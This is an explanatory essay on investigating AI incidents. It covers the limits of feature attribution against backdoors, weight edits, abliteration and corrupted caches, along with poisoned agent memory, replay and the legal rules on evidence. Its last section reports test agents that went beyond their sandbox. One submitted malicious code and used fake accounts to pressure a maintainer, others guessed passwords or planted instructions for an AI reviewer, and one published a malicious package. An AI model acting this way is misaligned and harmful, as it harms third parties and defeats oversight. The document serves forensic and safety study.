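This is useful evidence, but it is far from enough to show that the model has no trigger. The calculation also requires a detection rate for the particular method, kind of model and kind of trigger, and Lin and colleagues' results show how much that rate can vary.

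An investigator would expect a normal attribution map from both a sound model and a backdoored one when the input is known to contain no trigger. Such a map therefore doesn't change the probability of a backdoor, however many clean inputs the investigator tests. Only a detector trained on other models might find something in the maps that a person can't see. A normal map also wouldn't rule out tampering that needs no trigger.

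As Lin and colleagues note, people can craft models whose explanations point to irrelevant regions, and researchers have trained backdoored models to keep the trigger out of their explanations. A detection rate measured on ordinary backdoors would not apply to such a model. Even the fall from 50% to 29% would therefore be unjustified if the attacker might have expected someone to check the maps.

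## What do attributions show when the weights or running state were altered?

An attacker doesn't need a trigger to change a model's decisions. They can alter its weights or its running state, which is what the system holds in memory while it works, and leave the input exactly as the user wrote it. A loan scorer with two features is enough to work out what attributions show in such cases:

f = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4

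Here x₁ is the applicant's income and x₂ their savings, in suitable units, and the bank approves any score above zero. An applicant with input (1, 1.5) scores 2 + 1.5 − 4 = −0.5, so the bank refuses the loan. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 2 to income and 1.5 to savings.

The results for this loan scorer follow from the formulas for the two methods and need no experiment. The evidence on how to detect such changes in real models comes mostly from experiments, whose results may not carry over to other models.

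### A changed constant

Suppose someone changes the constant from −4 to −3. The applicant's score rises to 0.5 and the bank approves the loan, but the attributions stay at 2 and 1.5. By completeness, the attributions for a model with an added constant c must sum to

[F(x) + c] − [F(x′) + c] = F(x) − F(x′)

The constant c cancels, so the total stays at 3.5. The individual attributions don't change either. A Shapley value averages differences between two outputs, and c cancels in each difference. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives, and the derivative of a constant is zero.

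*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* gives a more general reason. A weighted sum of D features has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), so a list of D scores cannot summarise it. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation also stay the same however much a network's final constant changes.

The change does raise the output for the baseline from −4 to −3. An investigator who had recorded the earlier value would notice this, so the baseline output is worth storing along with the attributions.

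The constant cancels only if the attributions explain the raw score. Suppose the bank converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and explains the probability instead. The change then raises the integrated gradients from 0.21 and 0.15 to 0.33 and 0.25. But income still gets 57% of the credit and savings 43%, so someone who sees only the new numbers would have no reason to suspect the change.

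Changing a constant inside the network can change some attributions. If the network computes the income term as 2 × ReLU(x₁ + b), lowering b from 0 to −0.5 reduces this term from 2 to 1 for the applicant and leaves it at 0 for the baseline. The integrated gradient for income therefore falls from 2 to 1, while the plain gradient stays at 2.

### An added function

Tampering can also add a function g that depends on the input. For a linear method,

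attributions for f + g = attributions for f + attributions for g

If g = x₁, the applicant's score is again 0.5, and the attributions are 3 and 1.5. These correctly describe the altered model. But an honest bank might have given income a weight of 3 from the start, and its model would have the same attributions. An investigator who has only the altered model cannot tell how much of the 3 comes from f and how much from g.

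With a clean copy of the model, the investigator can subtract (2, 1.5) from (3, 1.5) and find that the tampering contributed (1, 0). The subtraction still misses any constant in g, as well as any g that is zero on every input used in the calculation, such as a backdoor whose trigger is absent.

### A hidden state

Now suppose the weights are intact, but the system adds a stored number h to every score:

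F = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 + h

Normally h is 0, but a fault or an attacker has set it to 1. The applicant's score is 0.5. Because h is the same for the input and the baseline, it cancels out, and the attributions for income and savings stay at 2 and 1.5.

Unlike an edited weight, h may disappear when the system restarts. If the investigator replays the application on a fresh system with h = 0, the score is −0.5, not the 0.5 in the log.

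| Change | Applicant's score | Baseline score | Attributions | Score in a fresh replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −4 | 2, 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Constant changed to −3 | 0.5 | −3 | 2, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Function x₁ added | 0.5 | −4 | 3, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden state h = 1 | 0.5 | −3 | 2, 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the table, only the failed replay distinguishes the hidden state from the changed constant. It shows that something added 1 to the original score, but it doesn't identify what did.

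If someone saved h, the investigator can treat it as a third feature with a baseline of 0. The attributions are then 2, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 4.5, the difference between 0.5 and −4. The 1 attributed to h is exactly the amount that reversed the decision.

### Weights, fine-tuning and cached context

In practice, some people edit the weights of public language models directly so that the models stop refusing harmful requests, which is known as abliteration. Others fine-tune a model (continue its training) on data chosen to add a harmful behaviour. Both methods usually alter many weights at once, so they resemble the added function more than the changed constant.

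In a real network, g is rarely a separate part that an investigator could find and remove. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) notes that studies consistently find that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model weights and uses its existing components rather than creating new ones.

In a language model, the closest counterpart of h is the key-value cache. It stores numbers that the attention layers computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Servers often share this cache between requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. The cache should depend only on the text, but a corrupted cache makes the model continue from a context that differs from the prompt. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) altered the cache without changing the visible prompt, which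 redirected the generated text to another topic in 64 of 324 configurations.

A one-bit error in the cache can change a model's answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated such errors in a model with 8 billion parameters. Each cached number has 16 bits, and an error in any one of 13 of them could change the answer but almost never made it incoherent. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen". The errors affected only requests that shared the corrupted text, and the error rate showed no sign of falling over the next 100 requests.

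An attribution method applied later would normally rebuild the cache from the prompt, so it would explain how likely a clean model was to write "Oxygen" rather than why the corrupted one did. This is an inference from the loan scorer, which Yamamoto and Matsuura did not test.

### Integrity hashes

An integrity hash is a short code computed from a file, designed to change if even one bit of the file changes. Checking it would immediately reveal that someone had altered the constant in the loan scorer, but not what the alteration does.

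*Lagged Coupling* (2026) required each checkpoint in a public collection to have a different hash. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. For one model, Pythia-2.8B, the check found checkpoints with different labels but identical weights. Checking the file sizes or whether the files loaded would not have caught this.

A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that if the hash comes from the same untrusted source as the model, it proves only that the download matches what the source supplied. Even a hash signed by a trusted publisher is no evidence that the model behaves well if the model was harmfully trained before the publisher computed the hash.

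The hash also has to cover everything that determines the output. *ShadowLogic* (2025) deals with backdoors in a model's computational graph, the list of operations the software performs with the weights. A hash of the weights doesn't detect them, so the paper recommends hashing or signing the whole graph.

Yamamoto and Matsuura applied the same idea to the cache. Their software computed a hash when it stored a block of the cache and checked the hash before each reuse. It caught all 120 simulated errors with no false alarms. The maintainers of vLLM, the serving software used in the tests, declined the patch because they considered such an attack implausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can physically reach a chosen block of the shared cache, though accidental memory errors could have similar effects.

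### Comparison with a reference model

Hashes are less useful when the owner has fine-tuned the model for a legitimate reason, because every update changes the hash. The investigator then needs to know whether the model changed in a suspicious way.

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, presented a method for this in May 2026. It first measures what normal updates look like. The software splits clean training data in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other, and repeats this 15 times. For each class that the network predicts, it makes a histogram of the values in a late layer, called a spectrum, and measures how far the histogram moves during fine-tuning. It then computes how unusual a new update is:

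D² = (d − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (d − μ)

Here d lists the new update's distances, one per class, μ is the average of these distances over clean updates, and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose there is one class and clean updates move the histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An update that moves it by 0.20 has D² = ((0.20 − 0.10)/0.02)² = 25. The method flags this update because 25 is above 10.8, a value that clean updates should exceed only once in 1,000 times.

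In experiments with four image datasets and eight kinds of backdoor, the new method's accuracy averaged 0.95 after one update. The best of three earlier detectors, which try to reconstruct the trigger, reached 0.75. When the networks went through one more round of clean fine-tuning, the new method's accuracy fell to 0.89, mainly because it flagged more clean updates.

These results are for small images and a single network design. The method also requires a clean earlier version of the network and clean training data. It doesn't identify the trigger or show what the backdoor does.

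*SilentCall* (2026) also stresses the need for a fair comparison in language models, because all fine-tuning moves the weights. It compared poisoned models with models fine-tuned the same way on the same data without the poisoned half. The poisoned models' weights moved further from the original weights at both sizes tested. Activations separated the two groups at 8 billion parameters but barely did so at 4 billion.

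Other methods try to show what fine-tuning taught the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated web text and translates the average difference in their activations into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". An AI agent with access to such results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training goal than agents that could only prompt the models. However, mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace.

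*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The best method extracted the main directions in which the weights had changed and translated them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that named the planted behaviour. The researchers knew which word to look for, so the method cannot yet serve as a detector.

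They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they came from fine-tuning in general and not from the backdoor. Some backdoors evaded the weight comparisons, others evaded the comparisons of activations and outputs, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

All these comparisons depend on having the right reference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) acknowledges that the original model's weights are not always available. A dishonest supplier might also provide an altered model as the reference. In the loan example, comparing the altered model with itself gives (3, 1.5) − (3, 1.5) = (0, 0), so the comparison would miss the tampering.

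Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, demonstrated this weakness in a real detector. The detector combines how well a model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones with how concentrated the weight changes are. On 57 abliterated models and 37 harmlessly modified ones, it had an AUC of 0.95. On model families not used to set its threshold, it flagged 90% of the abliterated models and 11% of the harmlessly modified ones. But when Hurtado used an already abliterated model as the reference, the detector missed the tampering in both models tested. Hurtado concludes that the reference needs a hash signed by its publisher or equivalent proof from secure hardware.

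### Attribution to internal units

Another option is to give scores to the network's constants and internal units as well as to its inputs. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that for a ReLU network with constants b₁, b₂ and so on,

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

For the original loan scorer, this gives 2 + 1.5 − 4 = −0.5. After the constant changes, it gives 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. The scores now include the altered constant, but −3 isn't suspicious in itself, so the investigator still needs to know that it used to be −4.

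The same applies to an added function. If g = x₁ passes through its own unit, that unit gets 1 point, but if the attacker instead raised the weight on income from 2 to 3, there is no new unit to find.

In real models, researchers use experiments such as activation patching to look for the units involved. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Lasnier et al., 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and traced the switch through three phases. The internal representation of the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In the middle phase, the signal travelled in directions that the model's normal processing of language identity doesn't interfere with, so a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

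That seems to conflict with the finding by Lasnier and colleagues that triggers reuse the model's normal language components. Both findings can be true, because one attention head can carry several signals in different directions. In both studies, the researchers knew the trigger and could compare runs with and without it, so they showed how to explain a planted behaviour already found, which is easier than discovering one.

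### Replaying the request

In the loan example, a failed replay is a clear sign of a hidden state because the calculation is exact. Language models are less predictable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, although the model always chose the most probable token. The outputs differed because of rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer rounded every result to a whole number, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would be 100 when added from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers were added first. On a server, the order can depend on how many requests it is processing.

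Karvonen and colleagues found that when the replay used the same random seed, over 98% of tokens matched those of a trusted copy. A single mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, so they look for unusual differences over many tokens.

Exact replay is possible with better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results identical to the last bit by matching the hardware type, software versions, numerical precision, how the work was divided among chips and the number of requests processed together. The exception was software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which has become rare.

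*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used replay to confirm bugs in serving software. One bug let a request reuse outdated cached context from another request. The model then gave fluent but wrong answers to maths problems, and the server reported no error. The answers stayed stable when the model ran alone or alongside a normal request, so ordinary variation was unlikely to explain the wrong answers.

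The test uses the first token where the replay differs from the original. For example, the original token might be "approved" and the replayed token "refused". If the replay gave "approved" a probability of 49% and "refused" 51%, rounding could explain the difference. If it gave "approved" only 0.1%, the original run was probably in a different state.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues also recorded when the server stored and reused each block of the cache. An investigator could also replace one block at a time with a clean version and check whether the answer changes back, but only if someone saved the cache before the server overwrote it. This test would be equivalent to treating h as a feature.

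## What can an investigator conclude from an attribution?

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident, though the phrase often means using AI to help with ordinary digital investigations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes it from auditing, which usually happens before a system goes into use. Forensic findings have to withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, and the investigator rarely has access to the whole system.

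Some writers count attribution among the techniques that investigators can borrow from research on explaining models. But researchers usually developed these techniques to explain how a model behaves in general, not to reconstruct one past event from preserved evidence.

### One incident, three investigators

In their example, a financial advisory firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The model reads the firm's standing instructions, the client's history and relevant documents that software pulls from a searchable collection, called a retrieval store. It can also carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

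Dehghantanha and Homayoun list these possible causes for such incidents:

- Data poisoning: someone planted harmful examples in the training data.
- A backdoor: the model misbehaves when a trigger appears.
- Prompt injection: the input, for example an email, contained instructions that the model followed.
- Retrieval poisoning: someone planted a document in the retrieval store.
- A jailbreak: a user talked the model out of its restrictions.
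- Drift: the system's behaviour changed over time.
- A supply-chain attack: someone replaced the model or another component before it reached the firm.
- No attack at all: an intact model produced a harmful output.

The model's provider has white-box access, which means it has the weights, the training data and the training records. If the firm supplies the exact text the model received, the provider can compute every kind of feature attribution, including gradients and scores for internal units. Suppose the word "retirement" in a client's question gets most of the credit for the fraudulent recommendation. A backdoor triggered by that word would produce this score, but so would poisoned training examples about pensions or an innocent tendency to recommend long-term products to older clients.

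To separate these causes, the provider in the example uses training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of parts of the input. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this a high-confidence finding, but warn that such techniques are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. They recommend treating the results as indicators rather than automatic proof of a cause.

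The advisory firm has grey-box access. It holds the logs, the instructions, the retrieval store and the records of the assistant's actions, but not the weights, so it cannot compute gradients. It can remove a document from the input, run the assistant many times and measure how often it still recommends the product. Suppose the rate falls from 90% to 2%. The document then gets nearly all the credit, but there are at least two possible reasons:

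| What the document contains | Firm's model, with document | Firm's model, without document | Clean model, with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that most models would follow | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| A harmless phrase that triggers a backdoor | 90% | 2% | 2% |

The firm's measurements are the same in both rows. Only a clean model would show whether the fault is in the document or the weights, and the firm may not have one. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's account, the firm finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. That counts against simple retrieval poisoning, but the firm still cannot tell whether the cause is poisoned training data, a backdoor or a replaced model.

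A regulator starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and their timing. It can send its own questions to the assistant and delete words from them, but the provider has updated the model since the incident, so the scores apply to a different model. It can also train a surrogate to imitate the recorded outputs, but then the scores apply to the surrogate. It cannot score instructions or documents that it has never seen. If the fraudulent advice came from the retrieval store, the regulator might learn only which words in a client's question caused the assistant to retrieve it. The regulator can establish that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not whether the cause was in the model or in its input.

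The same ambiguity exists outside language models. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that identify devices by their radio signals. If such a model misidentifies a device, the cause may be tampering, a change in the radio channel or a hidden backdoor.

### Blaming the model for a poisoned memory

An attack can continue if investigators mistake its cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that share a memory of documents. In their opening example, three agents prepare financial reports, and someone uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy. It leads the agents to include customer numbers that the company's real rules forbid. The company blames the model and retrains it, but the document stays in the memory and the violations return.

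The team took 64 failures they had caused in this way and applied three methods that search an agent's logs for the cause. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another correctly attributed 32 to the memory and wrongly attributed the other 32 to the model. The third classified every case as ambiguous. Earlier research had reported an accuracy of 53.5% on ordinary agent failures.

These methods analyse logs and are not feature attributions, so the result does not measure how well attributions would have done. An attribution over the whole input might have done better, because the forged policy was part of the text the agents read. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent cited the policy in its written reasoning.

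Still, feature attributions can fail for similar reasons. If the retrieved documents are missing from the log, or the investigator scores only the user's request, the forged policy cannot receive a score. If the policy receives a high score, that shows only that the agents relied on a policy document, as they were supposed to, and the investigator would still have to discover that it was forged.

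Ahad and colleagues had more success with an experiment in which they removed memory entries one at a time, reran the agents and checked whether the violation stopped. This identified the right entry in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios in which the violation recurred on a rerun, with no false alarms in 14 scenarios without an attack. In the other three attack scenarios, one model kept writing patient identifiers after the removal because it picked them up from the clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs.

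This experiment is close to a removal-based attribution in which each memory entry is a feature. It therefore also fails when causes are redundant, for example when two forged policies contain the same rule.

### What has to be on record

An attribution computed today is evidence about a past event only if it describes the computation that took place then. The investigator therefore needs the exact input, including the instructions and retrieved documents that the software added to the user's message. A chat transcript usually contains only what the user could see.

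The investigator also needs the version of the model that produced the answer. Providers sometimes update or retire a model without telling its users, and a version name copied from a log doesn't prove which weights were used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an output to the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions behind it. They describe this as a missing capability.

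Settings such as the random seed and how the software chooses each token matter too. So does the running state, because a corrupted cache can change an answer without changing the input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations and cached context in a chip's memory come first, because the next request may overwrite them. Recovering them usually requires recording equipment installed before the incident. The assembled input comes second and is usually lost unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last longest, but the provider usually keeps them, so whoever first notices the harm often cannot get access to them.

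An investigator who reports an attribution should state the baseline. For the financial assistant, an investigator could compare the suspicious document with an empty page or with an honest description of another product. The first comparison measures the effect of having any document there, and the second isolates what was unusual about this one.

Finally, the investigator needs to know how often the method is wrong in cases like this one. They can estimate this by planting documents with known effects in similar conversations on the same model. Suppose the method ranks a document first in 80% of the cases where it caused the recommendation, and in 20% of those where it didn't. A first-place ranking then multiplies the odds that the document was the cause by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the investigator initially put the probability at 25%, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. Without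 both rates, the investigator can't work out how much the ranking should change their estimate.

In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogued the traces that an AI system leaves at each stage of its life and asked which ones investigators can analyse with established techniques. They found that nobody had yet evaluated explanation methods for their forensic value. Most of these methods require valid input data, which an investigator may not have. Their results are also hard to defend in court because the uncertainty has not been measured.

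According to their classification, established techniques can show what actions an AI system took and whether someone replaced the model during deployment, but linking those actions to the user's input requires new techniques. They recommend starting with ordinary evidence, such as audit results and version histories, and often examining the model last. The classification rests partly on their judgement, and they tried the catalogue on only one real investigation. But their point about uncertainty doesn't depend on how they sorted the techniques.

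### A repeatable score can still mislead

Vela and Pellicer (2026) are more optimistic in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They propose including SHAP scores in forensic reports. They argue that explanations in these reports must be faithful, reproducible and understandable to people outside the field, and that SHAP meets all three requirements. Their system uses 100 decision trees to label network connections as normal or malicious. SHAP then scores measurements such as a connection's duration and bytes per second.

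For decision trees, software can compute Shapley values exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Vela and Pellicer also record hashes, settings and timestamps, so another expert can repeat the analysis and get the same numbers. This is an advantage, since nobody can check a score that changes with every run.

But a reproducible result can still be wrong or misleading. For example, every expert who scored the loan model with the changed constant would get the same numbers and miss the tampering.

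Vela and Pellicer trained detectors on artificial data to avoid training on the original evidence. On one dataset, the detector scored 0.96 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.97 for a detector trained on real traffic. On another, the detector trained on artificial data scored only 0.24, compared with 0.97 for the one trained on real traffic, and about 78% of its alerts were false. SHAP scores for the poor detector would be just as reproducible as those for the good one.

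The claim of faithfulness is also too strong. An exact Shapley value is the correct answer to one question about the detector's behaviour, but it doesn't describe the steps inside the trees. Vela and Pellicer point out that the highest-scoring measurements match known signs of an attack, which makes the detector easier to defend in court. This match makes the explanation plausible, but a court could then trust it for the wrong reason, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

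Vela and Pellicer acknowledge that SHAP scores don't show what caused an event, and say that reports must state this clearly. They suggest reporting, for instance, that long connections and large data transfers together form an anomaly consistent with data theft. SHAP can support the claim that these measurements raised the detector's score, but evidence of theft has to come from elsewhere, such as the stolen files.

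No practising forensic examiner had tested their framework. It also applies to explaining a tool that the investigator runs, with the model and data at hand. When the AI system is itself under investigation, the original input or model may be gone, in which case the investigator cannot even reproduce the attribution.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

In the financial example, the firm would benefit if the blame fell on the model, and the provider if it fell on the retrieval store. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations are unsuitable when the party providing them and the party receiving them have opposing interests. A bank that expects a lawsuit wants an explanation that is hard to contest, rather than the most informative one, which a developer would want when looking for a bug.

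The bank doesn't need to falsify anything. The loan scorer refused an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1.5, giving a score of −0.5. Suppose the bank explains the refusal by comparing the applicant with someone it approved. Two approved applicants each scored 1.5, and the attributions depend on which of them it chooses:

| Approved applicant used as the baseline | Credit to income | Credit to savings | Total |
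|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1, savings 3.5 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Income 2, savings 1.5 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If the applicant complains that the bank relies too much on income, the bank can use the first comparison and truthfully report that income contributed nothing to the difference. Both rows satisfy completeness, and any expert could reproduce them.

Bordt and colleagues identify four such choices: the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs it accepts from those it refuses. The boundary is a choice because different models can make nearly the same decisions. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores differed even for a case on which they agreed. A company could therefore deploy whichever model has the more convenient explanations.

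The problem also affects counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person. An outsider also may not notice that a model is useless. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

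They conclude that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. If society won't allow a company any discretion, they see only one option, which is to ban the opaque model and use one designed to be understandable.

Their examples are decisions about individuals, based on tables of data. An investigator looking at a past incident can remove some of this freedom. A trustworthy hash of the model, recorded before the incident, prevents the provider from substituting a model with more convenient explanations. The parties can also agree on the method, settings and baseline before anyone sees a score, and disclose every attribution they compute. This stops them from picking a favourable result afterwards, but other baselines would have been just as legitimate.

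### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires records and incident reports, but it doesn't prescribe any attribution method. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must record events automatically (Article 12), and their providers must report serious incidents (Article 73). A company that uses such a system must inform the provider and the authorities about an incident, and it takes over the reporting duty if it cannot reach the provider.

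As adopted in 2024, Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An attribution could help the provider make that judgement. Until the provider has informed the authorities, the article also bars it from altering the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. For example, retraining the financial assistant straight away could destroy the model that an investigator needs to examine.

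In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found that the draft Act contained no general duty to explain decisions. Article 86 of the final version lets people request an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system and significantly affect them. The company that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A list of scores could help explain the main elements, but it doesn't describe the procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed the result. The article also doesn't specify a baseline, so the bank can still use either of the two approved applicants.

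The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice as such, so these articles fit the loan model better than the financial assistant. The duties begin on different dates for different systems, so an investigator has to check which duties applied on the day of the incident.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already covers experts who rely on AI to reach their conclusions. The rule requires their testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An expert who presents an attribution would have to meet this standard, and the opposing side could object that nobody has measured the method's error rate.

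The committee has also drafted a Rule 707, which would apply the same standard to AI output presented without an expert, such as a facial recognition match reported by someone who only ran the software. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the proposal for now. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the draft back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are moving towards shelving the project.

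The draft still suggests how courts might assess such evidence. Under an attached note, judges would consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether tests have validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have examined it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find the method unreliable. The party presenting the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low.

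### Which conclusions an attribution supports

The table applies to an investigator who has the original input, model version, settings and running state, and who has stated the baseline and measured the method's error.

| Conclusion | Does an attribution support it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from the stated baseline, this document got more credit for the output than the others did | Yes | None |
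| The output depends on this feature somewhere between the baseline and the input | Yes, if integrated gradients or Shapley values with a fixed baseline give a score larger than the measured error | None |
| Without this document, the assistant would not have recommended the product | Only with other evidence | Repeated runs without the document |
| This phrase triggers a backdoor | Only with other evidence | The phrase in other prompts, and the same prompts on a clean model |
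| A forged document misled an intact model | Only with other evidence | Upload records, runs without the document, and a check of the model against a trusted copy |
| The model has no backdoor | No | Searches for triggers and comparison with a trusted model, though neither can fully rule one out |
| Nobody altered the weights or running state (either change can leave the scores the same) | No | Trusted hashes, saved state and an exact replay |
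| Poisoned training data caused the behaviour | No | Training records, and a model trained without the suspect data |
| The network reached its answer by particular internal steps | No | Experiments that change those steps |
| A particular person intended the harm | No | Access logs, messages and witnesses |

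## How have real AI incidents been reconstructed?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

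In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI reran this case with altered text and questioned the model about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same run closely, then eight others. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password in six of those eight runs. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer.

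In September, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents. The prompts told Claude models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and an early version of Opus 4.6 took over a third party's machine.

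AISI's report and Anthropic's September assessment both relied on transcripts, reruns with altered text, and questions to the models. Anthropic also examined activations. Neither document lists feature attribution among its methods.

### What the transcripts left open

An agent's transcript contains its actions, the results of its tool calls, and the reasoning it writes between actions (its chain of thought). Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search found three incidents but missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

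A transcript can also contain text that the model under investigation didn't write. The log of the AISI incident contained summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, and one of them included a refusal to continue. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the case with summarised reasoning, such refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. They think the refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. Someone with only the log might have concluded that Mythos 5 had hesitated.

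Anthropic at first misread its incidents even with the models' complete reasoning. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated and so appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew this account and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. AISI had been more cautious. In August, its researchers said they were unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

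### Rerunning the model with altered text

To test a suspected cause, an investigator can edit the transcript, let the model continue from that point, and count how often it still takes the harmful action:

effect of the edit = P(action | edited transcript) − P(action | original transcript)

This kind of replay changes only the input text and keeps the weights the same. It resembles a removal-based attribution for one feature chosen by the investigator. But the model writes a new continuation, so the result includes any influence that passes through its later reasoning.

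Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target. Another model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

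With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked or prepared to attack in 25 out of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be as low as about 89%. So a lack of information about the maintainer doesn't fully explain the attacks. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the count to 3 out of 25.

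Anthropic found a similar gap in the PyPI incident. It replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. It abandoned the planned upload route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

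Opus 4.7 responded to different information. The table shows how often it engaged with the real company's systems after Anthropic added one piece of text:

| Added text | Any contact | Changing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
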